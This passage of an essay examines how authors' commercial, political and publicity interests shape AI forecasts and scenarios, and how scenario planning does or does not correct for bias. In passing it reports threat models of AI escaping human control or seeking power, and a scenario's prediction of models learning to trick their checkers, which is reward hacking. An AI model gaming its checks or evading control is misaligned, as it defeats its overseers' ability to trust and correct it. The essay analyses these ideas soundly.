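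Within those assumptions he often argues against his commercial interest. He rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, because cells divide at their own speed, experiments on people take years, and some data don't exist yet. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". He also gives reasons that a biologist could dispute without having an opinion of Anthropic. He thinks a greater number of talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, partly because scientists have been slow to make them. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

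Amodei published the gloomy counterpart, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. It covers AIs with aims of their own, terrorists, dictators, mass unemployment and harms that nobody has foreseen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted 38 pages and mentioned that AI was by then doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei writes that he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but a reader will probably remember that he also gives powerful AI a "very strong chance" of arriving within a few years.

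Some of the essay is awkward for its author. Amodei lists AI companies among the groups that might abuse AI to gain power, and says they could use their products to brainwash their customers. He supports progressive taxation, which governments could aim specifically at AI companies.

Dario Amodei's policy recommendations favor Anthropic, the company he runs. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian governments would build it instead. He wants the United States to refuse to sell advanced chips to China, and democracies to use the time this gains to build AI more carefully. This plan would let Anthropic continue its work while holding back its Chinese competitors.

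None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to examine his claim that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. *AI 2040* assumes the opposite, that declared chips and foreign inspectors could make a pause hold. Whether they could depends on facts about chips and inspections, not on who profits.

Commentators gave the interest different weights. Quartz described the warning as coming from a podium built out of venture capital. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the warning, and found it consistent with everything Amodei had written before. Amodei claims that Anthropic gave the same cautious advice in 2023 and 2024, when worrying about AI was fashionable in politics, and in 2025 and 2026, when it wasn't. If so, short-term political advantage doesn't explain the message, although a longer-term commercial advantage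 still could.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is less forthcoming about his position. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) says that the takeoff to superintelligence has started and that the 2030s will bring abundant intelligence and energy. He mentions "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away" in a sentence that goes on to say how much richer the world will be. He proposes first solving the safety problem of getting AI to do what people really want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't estimate the chance that the first step fails or say what should happen if it does.

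The essay's most precise figures are about his product's use of electricity and water, which people have complained about. He writes that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, but he gives no figure for any danger.

Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! began its review, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by calling Altman hardly a disinterested observer. It thought the persuasion in his essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, started with the title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views, then accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman does concede that people will make plenty of mistakes and that "some things will go really wrong". He expects society to learn and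 adapt, which is reasonable if the mistakes leave it able to do so.

In April 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team published a paper of policy proposals, including a shorter working week and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Goldman (2026) collected reactions to it in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. The most useful came from Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, who called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate. She thought this was a reason to make sure other people finish the conversation, but not to dismiss the paper.

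In the paper, OpenAI treats superintelligence as on its way and discusses how to share the proceeds, but it gives no tax rate, size or start date for the fund. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Some of the independent work on the proposals will therefore depend on OpenAI's money and products. The company does acknowledge its stake. The Decoder quotes its admission that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

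Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, described OpenAI's paper as an advertisement from a company under pressure to go public. Anton Leicht, who had also challenged the pace of *AI 2027*, wrote on X that the paper provided "cover for regulatory nihilism" because the large changes it proposed would not happen unless someone did the heavy political work. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also raised the suspicion of self-interest, but called the paper more comprehensive than anything governments had produced.

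These readings are all guesses about motives. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, pointed to political spending, which is easier to check. He welcomed the paper's suggestions on auditing AI companies and reporting incidents. But he told Goldman that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had attacked Alex Bores, the congressional candidate who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Calvin isn't neutral either, since he accuses OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode. Still, anyone can compare the laws a company praises with the candidates its executives pay to defeat.

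### Investors

An AI laboratory eventually needs its products to work, but an investor can profit from a scenario that never comes true if other people believe it until he sells his shares.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, extended trends in computing power to forecast enormous construction of data centres and power plants, and expected the American government to take charge of the effort. He went on to run a hedge fund that invests based on the same view. Investors who believed his forecast would buy into chips and electricity, the subjects he wrote about most.

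The author stands to lose money on the fund if the essay's forecast is wrong, which is a reason to think he believes it. But once he owns the shares, each person he persuades may help push up their price. A July 2026 headline on Fortune's *Short Sellers* page reported that the fund "nearly blew up", so the risk he took was real. The near-failure isn't much of a test of the essay, though, since a few bad months can ruin a fund even if its long-run forecast is right.

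Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the opposite kind of story on Sunday 22 February 2026. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In it, extremely capable AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who stop spending, and unemployment has passed 10 percent. Alap Shah, the chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, proposed the idea and developed it with Citrini. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the opening, where the authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they only wanted to model a neglected possibility.

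On the Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. TheStreet Pro called the report the main reason, but noted that its authors had clearly said they weren't predicting anything. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction. Other AI news may also have contributed. According to AllMind's *IBM's rout, 'ghost' GDP*, IBM fell by 13.2 percent that day, its worst since 2000, after Anthropic suggested that its coding tool could modernise the old software that runs on IBM's mainframes.

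Nobody can separate the two causes from one day's prices. Nor can anyone tell from them how many people thought the crisis likely, because a trader who finds the story absurd will still sell if he expects others to panic. The episode does show that a label such as "not a prediction" may not protect an audience with money at stake.

Oninvest reports that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had not bet against DoorDash, American Express or ServiceNow, three companies whose shares collapsed after Citrini's report named them. For those three, this answers the obvious suspicion that he was betting on a fall. His portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that benefit from AI, and critics had accused him of being too optimistic about the market. But Citrini could still gain from the attention, because it sells research and the report made the little-known firm famous within a week.

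Shah's interest was partly political. Two days after publication, he called for a tax on windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). A reader who finds the collapse of spending believable has already accepted part of the case for the tax. But Shah might equally have worked out the danger first and then looked for a remedy, and readers can't tell from the story which came first.

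The rebuttal also came from a firm that makes its money in the markets. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's argument that the essay's authors had ignored basic macroeconomics. A critic could dismiss both the essay and the rebuttal because of the firms' financial interests, but someone who applied that rule consistently would have almost nobody left to learn from about the economy.

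### Campaigners and critics

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that depends on donations. It has no product to sell, but its income and its influence in Washington grow when people fear superintelligence. Its stories concentrate on humans losing control of AI and on the race with China, and give little space to futures in which AI disappoints.

A group that exists to warn about AI will publish warnings almost regardless of how dangerous AI is, so one more warning is weak evidence of danger. The reasons people had for starting the group are better evidence, and readers can examine them. The project that published *AI 2040* exists because several people with other careers open to them had already concluded that the danger was serious. It has mostly responded to charges of bias by making its work easy to criticize. It published its code and its odds, and it asked Richard Ngo to make public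 his remaining objections to *AI 2040*, which a group that wanted only to frighten people would have little reason to do.

Sceptics have interests too, although people accuse them of it less often. Gary Marcus has argued for years that the dominant approach to AI has basic flaws, and his books, newsletter and public reputation are built on that argument. He gains when a famous system fails and loses when one succeeds. His writing, including his attack on *AI 2027*, dwells on errors and missing explanations. In his favour, he publicly offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. The bet doesn't make his forecast correct, but it is some evidence that he wants more than attention.

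Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because businesses, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, is about AI products that don't work as advertised, so they would be somewhat embarrassed if AI suddenly transformed everything.

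*AI as Normal Technology* describes today's AI, predicts its future, and recommends how to treat it. The paper is open about combining these claims, and about presenting a worldview without trying to answer every argument for superintelligence. That openness helps, but the three claims still need separate evidence. Someone who likes the recommendation, which is to make society more resilient and avoid drastic limits on who may build AI, may accept the prediction along with it. Readers of *AI 2040* can make the same mistake in the other direction.

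### Forecasters who are paid to be noticed

Every publisher here wants attention, and economists have studied how that desire affects forecasts. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) set out to explain why many economists' forecasts are far from the average forecast. The average is more accurate than almost any single economist's forecast, and newsletters publish it, so an economist who cared only about accuracy could copy it.

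They suggested that employers pay economists partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. The press celebrates the forecaster who came closest and rarely mentions the one who did worst. If several people were equally close, they share the glory. In the model, all economists have the same information, and one who predicts the value *x* can expect to earn:

base pay − *s*(*µ* − *x*)² + *b* × *P* × *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*)

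Here *µ* is the average value that everyone expects, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is right, *n*(*x*) is the number of economists predicting it, and *P* is the value of the publicity. The employer sets *s*, the weight on accuracy, and *b*, the weight on publicity. The middle term is a penalty for predicting a value far from *µ*. The last term is a reward for picking a number that could well come true and that few others have picked.

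Suppose 100 economists all agree on the probabilities in the second column below.

| Growth next year | Probability all 100 accept | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | Forecasters if only publicity pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 3% | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 10 |

In the last column nobody can gain by switching to another prediction. Someone predicting 3 percent has a 40 percent chance of being right and would share the prize with 39 others, and someone predicting 1 percent has a 10 percent chance and would share it with nine. Sixty of the hundred economists therefore publish a figure they don't consider the most likely. A newspaper would report deep disagreement among them, although they all agree on how likely each figure is.

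Laster and colleagues compared the model with 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms sent to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Of 38 firms with long records, only one was more accurate than the average forecast over the whole period. Four beat the average in the first half and ten in the second, but none in both. As the model implies, banks and industrial companies, which use forecasts to make their own plans, stayed closest to the average, while independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from favourable publicity, strayed furthest from it.

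They also checked whether economists favour outcomes that suit their employers, and found no sign that they do. The check was weak, because nearly every firm wants growth. Takatoshi Ito found this bias in exchange-rate forecasts in 1990, where a stronger currency helps some firms and hurts others, though he couldn't tell whether the forecasters were fooling themselves or responding to their employers' incentives. A wish for publicity therefore pulls a forecaster away from the crowd in either direction, while a commercial stake pulls him towards one outcome.

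The publicity effect should carry over to AI at least in part. Newsletter writers, small think tanks and independent critics depend on being noticed, much as independent economists do, and they can get noticed by predicting a date or a catastrophe that nobody else has. This may explain some of the gap between alarmed and dismissive authors, whose private estimates may be closer together than their essays suggest.

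Most of the differences between the two cases suggest that publicity distorts AI scenarios more than economic forecasts. An economist in the model wins publicity only if his forecast comes true, which stops him from publishing absurd ones. An AI scenario gets most of its readers in the first weeks, years before anyone can check whether it was right. The economists' errors also tend to cancel out, because a forecast of 5 percent growth is about as newsworthy as a forecast of 1 percent. But good-story bias favours sudden catastrophes over slow progress, so the average of published AI scenarios could be badly wrong even if the average of growth forecasts isn't.

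The evidence is indirect. The study did not measure how much anyone wanted publicity, and independent economists might stray from the middle because they are overconfident or use unusual methods. The study gives reason to expect that publishers who want more attention will make predictions further from the middle, but it doesn't show how much to correct for this.

### Are warnings of doom a sales pitch?

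Critics of the laboratories often argue that talk of catastrophe is a form of advertising. A company that warns that its software could end civilisation is also claiming that the software is powerful, which appeals to investors. Fear of future machines draws attention away from complaints about present ones. If governments respond with costly safety rules, large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't.

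Amodei himself offers some support for this. He writes that many people told him speaking up for regulation would hurt Anthropic, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. Anthropic's products also improved that year, so the rise doesn't show whether the warnings helped, but they clearly didn't ruin the company. The charge also fits the way laboratories warn, which is to describe terrible dangers and then conclude that they should carry on building.

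The idea that these warnings are advertising fits the wider record less well. Amodei says the argument that AIs would seek power is at least 20 years old, and Bostrom was writing about human extinction in 2002, long before companies sold chatbots. Some of the people who warn most loudly want policies that would do AI companies serious harm. MIRI's staff have argued for years that nobody should build superhuman AI, and *AI 2040*'s plan would stop all new training for a time. A company might advertise its product as dangerous, but it is unlikely to ask the government to stop production.

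AI laboratories do not all behave as if fear sold best. Altman called his singularity gentle, and OpenAI's president funded attacks on the sponsor of a safety law. Some in the industry evidently think that warnings cost them money. Noema notes that Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, a powerful customer, over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That shows Anthropic will sometimes act on its principles at its own expense, though the dispute was about how people use AI, not whether AI might escape control.

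Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is the strongest case against the charge that people publish AI scenarios to talk up AI companies. He left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused to sign.

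His sacrifice is better evidence of what he believed than of what will happen. Suppose it proves that he was sincere, and that well-informed insiders come to fear a catastrophe 30 percent of the time if the danger is real and 15 percent of the time if it isn't. A reader who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the danger was real should then raise that to 33 percent. For the reader to reach the 60 percent in the earlier example, insiders would have to be six times as likely to become alarmed when the danger is real as when it isn't. He also now leads an organisation that gains from alarm, so his sacrifice in 2024 is a better guide to his sincerity than anything the project publishes today.

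If the charge of self-interest were entirely right about the laboratories, readers should ignore the laboratories' warnings. They would still have to consider the case made by Kokotajlo and MIRI, and the technical arguments, which are no weaker because a company profits from repeating them.

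## Whether scenario planning corrects its authors' preferences

An author who badly wants one future could guard against that preference by also writing about futures she would hate. Scenario planning makes this routine by having a team write several contrasting stories about the future and test its plans against all of them. The French government, RAND and the American military took up the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) defines scenarios as coherent and credible stories, not "projections, predictions, or preferences".

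### How the method works

Planners first look for critical uncertainties, which matter a great deal to the organisation and could go either way. They give each one two extreme but believable outcomes, then combine the outcomes into stories. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early attempt at Shell's French company. The planners picked two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French rules that favoured national oil companies, which gave them four stories.

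Each added uncertainty doubles the number of combinations. The British government's science advisers used five uncertainties for their first set of AI scenarios in 2023, which gave them 32 combinations. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), they removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

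Writers turn each surviving combination into a story, and the organisation asks how its plans would fare in each story. Suppose a government is considering whether to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and whether to create a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The defences help in almost every AI future, so planners would call them robust. The fund is worth its cost only if AI replaces many workers, so the government might design it now and wait for signs of mass lay-offs before paying for it.

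Most planners decline to say how likely each story is. The founders at Shell were less strict about this, and it made a difference.

### Three miracles at Shell

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a company most needs a warning. He also thought managers judged everything against their mental picture of the world. Shell's managers expected oil demand to grow steadily while the company drilled, built refineries and expanded. A single forecast of trouble would have set one planner's opinion against the experience of the whole management.

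In 1972 his team therefore presented two families of stories. In the A family, oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. In the B family there was enough oil, as most managers assumed, and the planners spelled out what that would take. One B story needed about ten years of low economic growth. Another kept both growth and plentiful oil, and the planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because all of these things had to happen together:

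1. Explorers had to find enormous reserves almost everywhere. Shell's own exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding what the world would need by 1985. The story required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.
2. Producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted, even if they couldn't spend the money and inflation ate away at it in the bank.
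3. Nothing could go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity to cover a war, an accident or an unusual peak in demand.

If four provinces each had an independent 30 percent chance of yielding oil, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent. Multiplying is safer here than in most forecasts about AI, because finding oil in Africa is little evidence of oil in Alaska.

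The count showed managers that the future they took for granted was the strange one. Top management paid attention, but Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the scenarios. The oil crisis came in autumn 1973, about two years earlier than in the A scenarios.

Wack was describing his own success twelve years later. His method also differed from scenario planning as most people now practise it, because his team judged which outcomes were likely. They thought the A family was the most likely and told managers so. They considered one of the B stories a "totally artificial construct", and in 1973 they dropped the B family. The miracles persuaded people because the exploration staff had estimated the odds of the first one. Without any judgement of likelihood, the three-miracles scenario would have been one of six equal stories, and a manager who wanted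 to expand could have picked it as his favourite.

### What the experiments found

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported evidence that scenario planning makes people less overconfident. Business students chose their own strategic questions and gave a best estimate and a range for quantities such as a profit margin or a market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a range of 8 to 10 percent for next year's profit margin might become 5 to 13 percent. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so widening them is often an improvement. But the study had no control group, and some students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked twice.

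His explanation is that scenarios exploit one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, people's tendency to be too sure of a single forecast.

Three years later Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite effect on confidence. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population in 50 years. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The two studies differed in design, and the business students knew more about what they were forecasting, so both results could be right in their own settings.

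Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency for people's choices to change with the wording of the options. Their participants, also students, rated their decisions as better too, but this is weaker evidence because people who have worked hard on a decision tend to think well of it.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested scenario planning on practitioners in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. At an American port, they asked transport executives and public planners whether the port agency should make each of 15 investments over 30 years, and how confident they were. They then randomly assigned each expert one scenario to read and discuss in a group, after which the experts judged the investments again. Later that day the groups explained their scenarios to one another, and everyone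 judged the investments a third time.

Between the first and last rounds, 70 percent of the judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. In a separate workshop, where experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest, the least flexible option's share of choices fell from 65 to 50 percent. That is a benefit if the experts had been committing too early.

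The middle round is more relevant to authors' influence. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts therefore tended to move in the direction of the scenario they had been assigned by chance, though those who had started out certain changed their minds much less often. Part of the effect may come from the group vote, because people like to agree with a position they have just taken in public. This round also had no control group.

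Showing people the opposite scenario as well doesn't reliably make their forecasts more balanced. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and some of them also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts from the scenario they were using, and were more confident in them. This may be because an optimistic scenario seems more optimistic beside a pessimistic one.

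The worst result for scenario planning came from Philip Tetlock's exercises with political experts, which he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, Tetlock had experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

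Support theory predicts something like this, since each story spells out one of the outcomes in detail. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100, but it wouldn't correct the estimates, because the stories may not have inflated every outcome equally. Foxes who specialised in the country made the largest errors. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd futures, so their estimates stayed closer to being consistent.

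The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the faulty arithmetic, because Canada is a single case and Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If they had approved it, the experts' raised estimates might have looked accurate.

Wider ranges and inflated probabilities could both come from the same process. A story that makes a future seem more likely will help someone who had ignored that future, but it will mislead someone who had already given it about the right weight. Planners can't tell from the exercise itself which participants it helped.

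### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Granger Morgan and David Keith made a well-known case against leaving probabilities out of scenarios in a 2008 paper on projections of energy use and carbon emissions. They argued that detailed storylines make the futures they describe easy to believe and lead people to overlook other possibilities. People who use a few such stories are therefore likely to underestimate the range of what could happen and make overconfident choices, the opposite of what the planners intend.

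Planners reply that giving scenarios probabilities would do more harm than leaving them out. An official who reads that one AI future has a 45 percent chance may plan for that one and forget the others, even though the figure is a guess about something without precedent. The Government Office for Science says that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* partly supports the planners, since it finds fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets. But it concludes that all the methods, including scenario planning, are problematic.

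Planners can leave out probabilities when a choice comes out well in every scenario, but many choices don't. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and saves £10 billion, but only if AI takes off. It is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 10 percent. An official who reads five scenarios, one of which includes a take-off, and treats them as equally likely will put the chance at 20 percent and buy it. Another who finds the take-off scenario far-fetched will in effect put the chance below 10 percent and refuse, and neither official has to defend the probability they used.

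A rough range would avoid most of the false precision. If the planners said "between 2 and 30 percent", officials would know that the decision was close and that reasonable people could differ, while "well under 1 percent" would make the decision easy.

### Who decides which stories to write

People who dislike a set of scenarios can replace it. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took commercial spaceflight seriously. Many leaders thought crewed commercial flights were unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. In 2020 SpaceX, a private company,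 carried NASA astronauts into orbit.

The rejected scenarios suggested that the centre could link NASA with companies and foreign agencies, an idea that later led to partnerships and a new senior technology post. Chermack and colleagues, several of them leading advocates of scenario planning, take this as a sign that the method can work slowly. The same article describes a study of 24 large Australian companies whose climate scenarios varied so much in their assumptions that firms could pick favourable futures.

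The two big AI scenario sets for policymakers are both less crude than that. The Government Office for Science published its second set in June 2026. It has six uncertainties, because the office separated job losses from AI adoption, and it scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. A 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete and access is cheap, and a 5 for security means AI stays under human control.

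| Story for 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales of five points allow 15,625 combinations, so five stories can show very few of the ways the uncertainties might interact. The only story with extremely capable AI, "Take-Off", also has the worst security and the worst cooperation. An official who reads it can't tell whether the danger comes from fast progress or from the reckless race that the writers paired with it. A sixth story with a 5 for both capability and security would help separate the two.

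The office also defined the ends of the scales. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than today's, and even a 1 for adoption means widespread use. Two of the report's main findings are that AI capabilities and adoption will continue to increase. Both may well be true, but the scale definitions had already built them into every scenario.

Another finding is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In "Open Frontier", many companies and nations compete instead. The office says that estimating likelihoods is outside the report's scope, but it evidently thinks this part of "Open Frontier" is less likely than the alternative. Saying so beside the story would be more useful.

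The stories leave out policy responses from the British government so that officials can add their own and see what changes. This is sensible for testing policies, but it makes some of the stories less likely. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment reaches recession levels and tax revenues fall while ministers do nothing new about AI, and no real government would hold back for long in those conditions. The stories also make an exception when it suits the plot. In "Augmented Growth", the most hopeful story, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance agree on shared safety standards for AI, so the story depends on a British policy.

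The office added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Balance is a reasonable aim for a set of test cases, but it isn't evidence that good and bad futures are equally likely. The scenario's position in the set may also affect how likely it seems. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article on Wack, managers who see three scenarios along one dimension tend to take the middle one as the most likely, and those who see an optimistic and a pessimistic one tend to settle on a point between them. Wack advised using three scenarios, one of them close to what managers already believed, and never more than four. The British set has five, roughly in order of AI's ability, with the most pleasant in the middle.

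### What the Centre for Future Generations left out

CFG, the Brussels think tank, has explained its choices more fully than most publishers. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can automate its own research and whether powerful models are free to download. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded the ones they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

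CFG's staff dropped as "irrelevant" every future in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable. Excluding this one pair of answers to two of the nine questions removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Such models always lead to disaster in the remaining scenarios because of this selection, so the pattern is not evidence about the models themselves.

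The surviving combinations became five scenarios with two endings each. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI, and faster in Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. A reader who gives all ten endings equal weight will put the chance of faster progress at 60 percent, a figure nobody at CFG has defended. The team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility.

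CFG sought comments from 20 outside experts and excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep out commercial interests, but this left other interests in place. The experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, but not Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor. CFG also used figures from *AI 2027* as an upper limit on the size of training runs. The British and Belgian scenario sets are not independent, since CFG cites the first British set to support its choice of method. When both include a rapid take-off with AI out of control, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

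Scenario names can also convey an opinion. Wack regretted that his 1972 scenarios had no proper names to convey what drove them. CFG chose "descriptive, memorable names", including "Decentralised mayhem" for a future in which freely available AI feeds a wave of cyberattacks. The British set uses the name "Open Frontier" for a similar future, with widespread malicious use that defences can't contain. A minister who read only the names would probably want to prevent the first future but explore the second.

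### Is there a business-as-usual future?

CFG's *The future of AI* tells policymakers that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". None of its ten endings could have contradicted this, because the team kept factors that could change high-stakes decisions, such as the direction of billions in investment. A future in which little needs deciding would not have met that criterion.

However, CFG supports the claim by arguing that AI's existing abilities are enough to change work and culture once people use them widely, not by relying on its stories. That argument is reasonable, and the selection can't have produced it. But whether the result counts as business as usual depends on how quickly it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, could accept CFG's premise and reject its conclusion about the 2020s.

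One of CFG's endings also comes close to the future that CFG rules out. In "A bright winter", AI stocks crash in 2027, the slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 people see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit".

Wack thought surprise-free scenarios rarely came true, but he considered them essential because managers who find nothing familiar in a set of scenarios will reject all of it. Many officials probably assume that AI will be one more wave of office software. A planner following Wack would write out that scenario and list the conditions it depends on. Progress would have to stall, firms would have to make little use of the models they already have, and no hostile government or criminal group could do much harm with them. Officials could then see how much they were assuming and dispute each condition.

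### Plateau after twenty months

CFG finished its text in April 2025, so there is now some evidence about Plateau, the scenario in which AI progress stalls. CFG listed four assumptions behind it. One cause could bring about most of them, so they weren't four separate miracles by Wack's test, and the scenario was worth taking seriously at the time. If models stopped improving for lack of good data, agents would keep failing at long tasks, firms would adopt them slowly, and investors would lose interest.

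| What Plateau assumes | What had happened by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| More computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, and progress has flattened further by late 2026 | Abilities kept growing fast, at least in software |
| Agents lose track during long tasks | Public models complete software tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, by METR's measure |
| Firms take years to build AI into complex work | Unsettled. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one |
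| Private funding for huge data centres dries up | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and planned much more for 2026 |

The user and spending figures up to 2025 come from the Government Office for Science. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them that year.

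Plateau got some details right. It predicted that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026 and that AI would improve most where a program can check the answer. It also described models that learn to trick the checker without mastering the task. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's figures measure structured, checkable work and don't show that AI can work as independently in messier jobs. So a weaker version of the second assumption may still hold outside software.

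For the story to get back on schedule, though, progress would have to stop within months, just as the spending peaks. That is possible, but it now looks like the kind of event Wack would have counted as a miracle.

Planners' slowest scenarios already assume more progress than they used to. In April 2025, CFG's slow scenario had progress flattening in 2026. In "Slow Burn", the slowest British scenario of June 2026, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The slowest and fastest scenarios in a set depend on what its experts find believable when they meet, so a future can drop out of the range either because events have ruled it out or because opinion has shifted.

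CFG never said how likely it thought any of its scenarios were, so it can't be faulted much for Plateau or credited for the faster ones.

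## How AI scenarios have compared with events

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives dates, test scores and sums of money, so readers can now compare its first year and a half with events and check whether its errors lean toward what its authors might want.

If a wish shaped the team's dates, it was most likely the wish for governments to slow AI down, since an early date makes that more urgent. If this wish distorts the team's judgement, events should keep happening later than they do in the story, and the team should shorten its forecasts more readily than it lengthens them. Dates that are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, and revisions in both directions, would be evidence against this bias.

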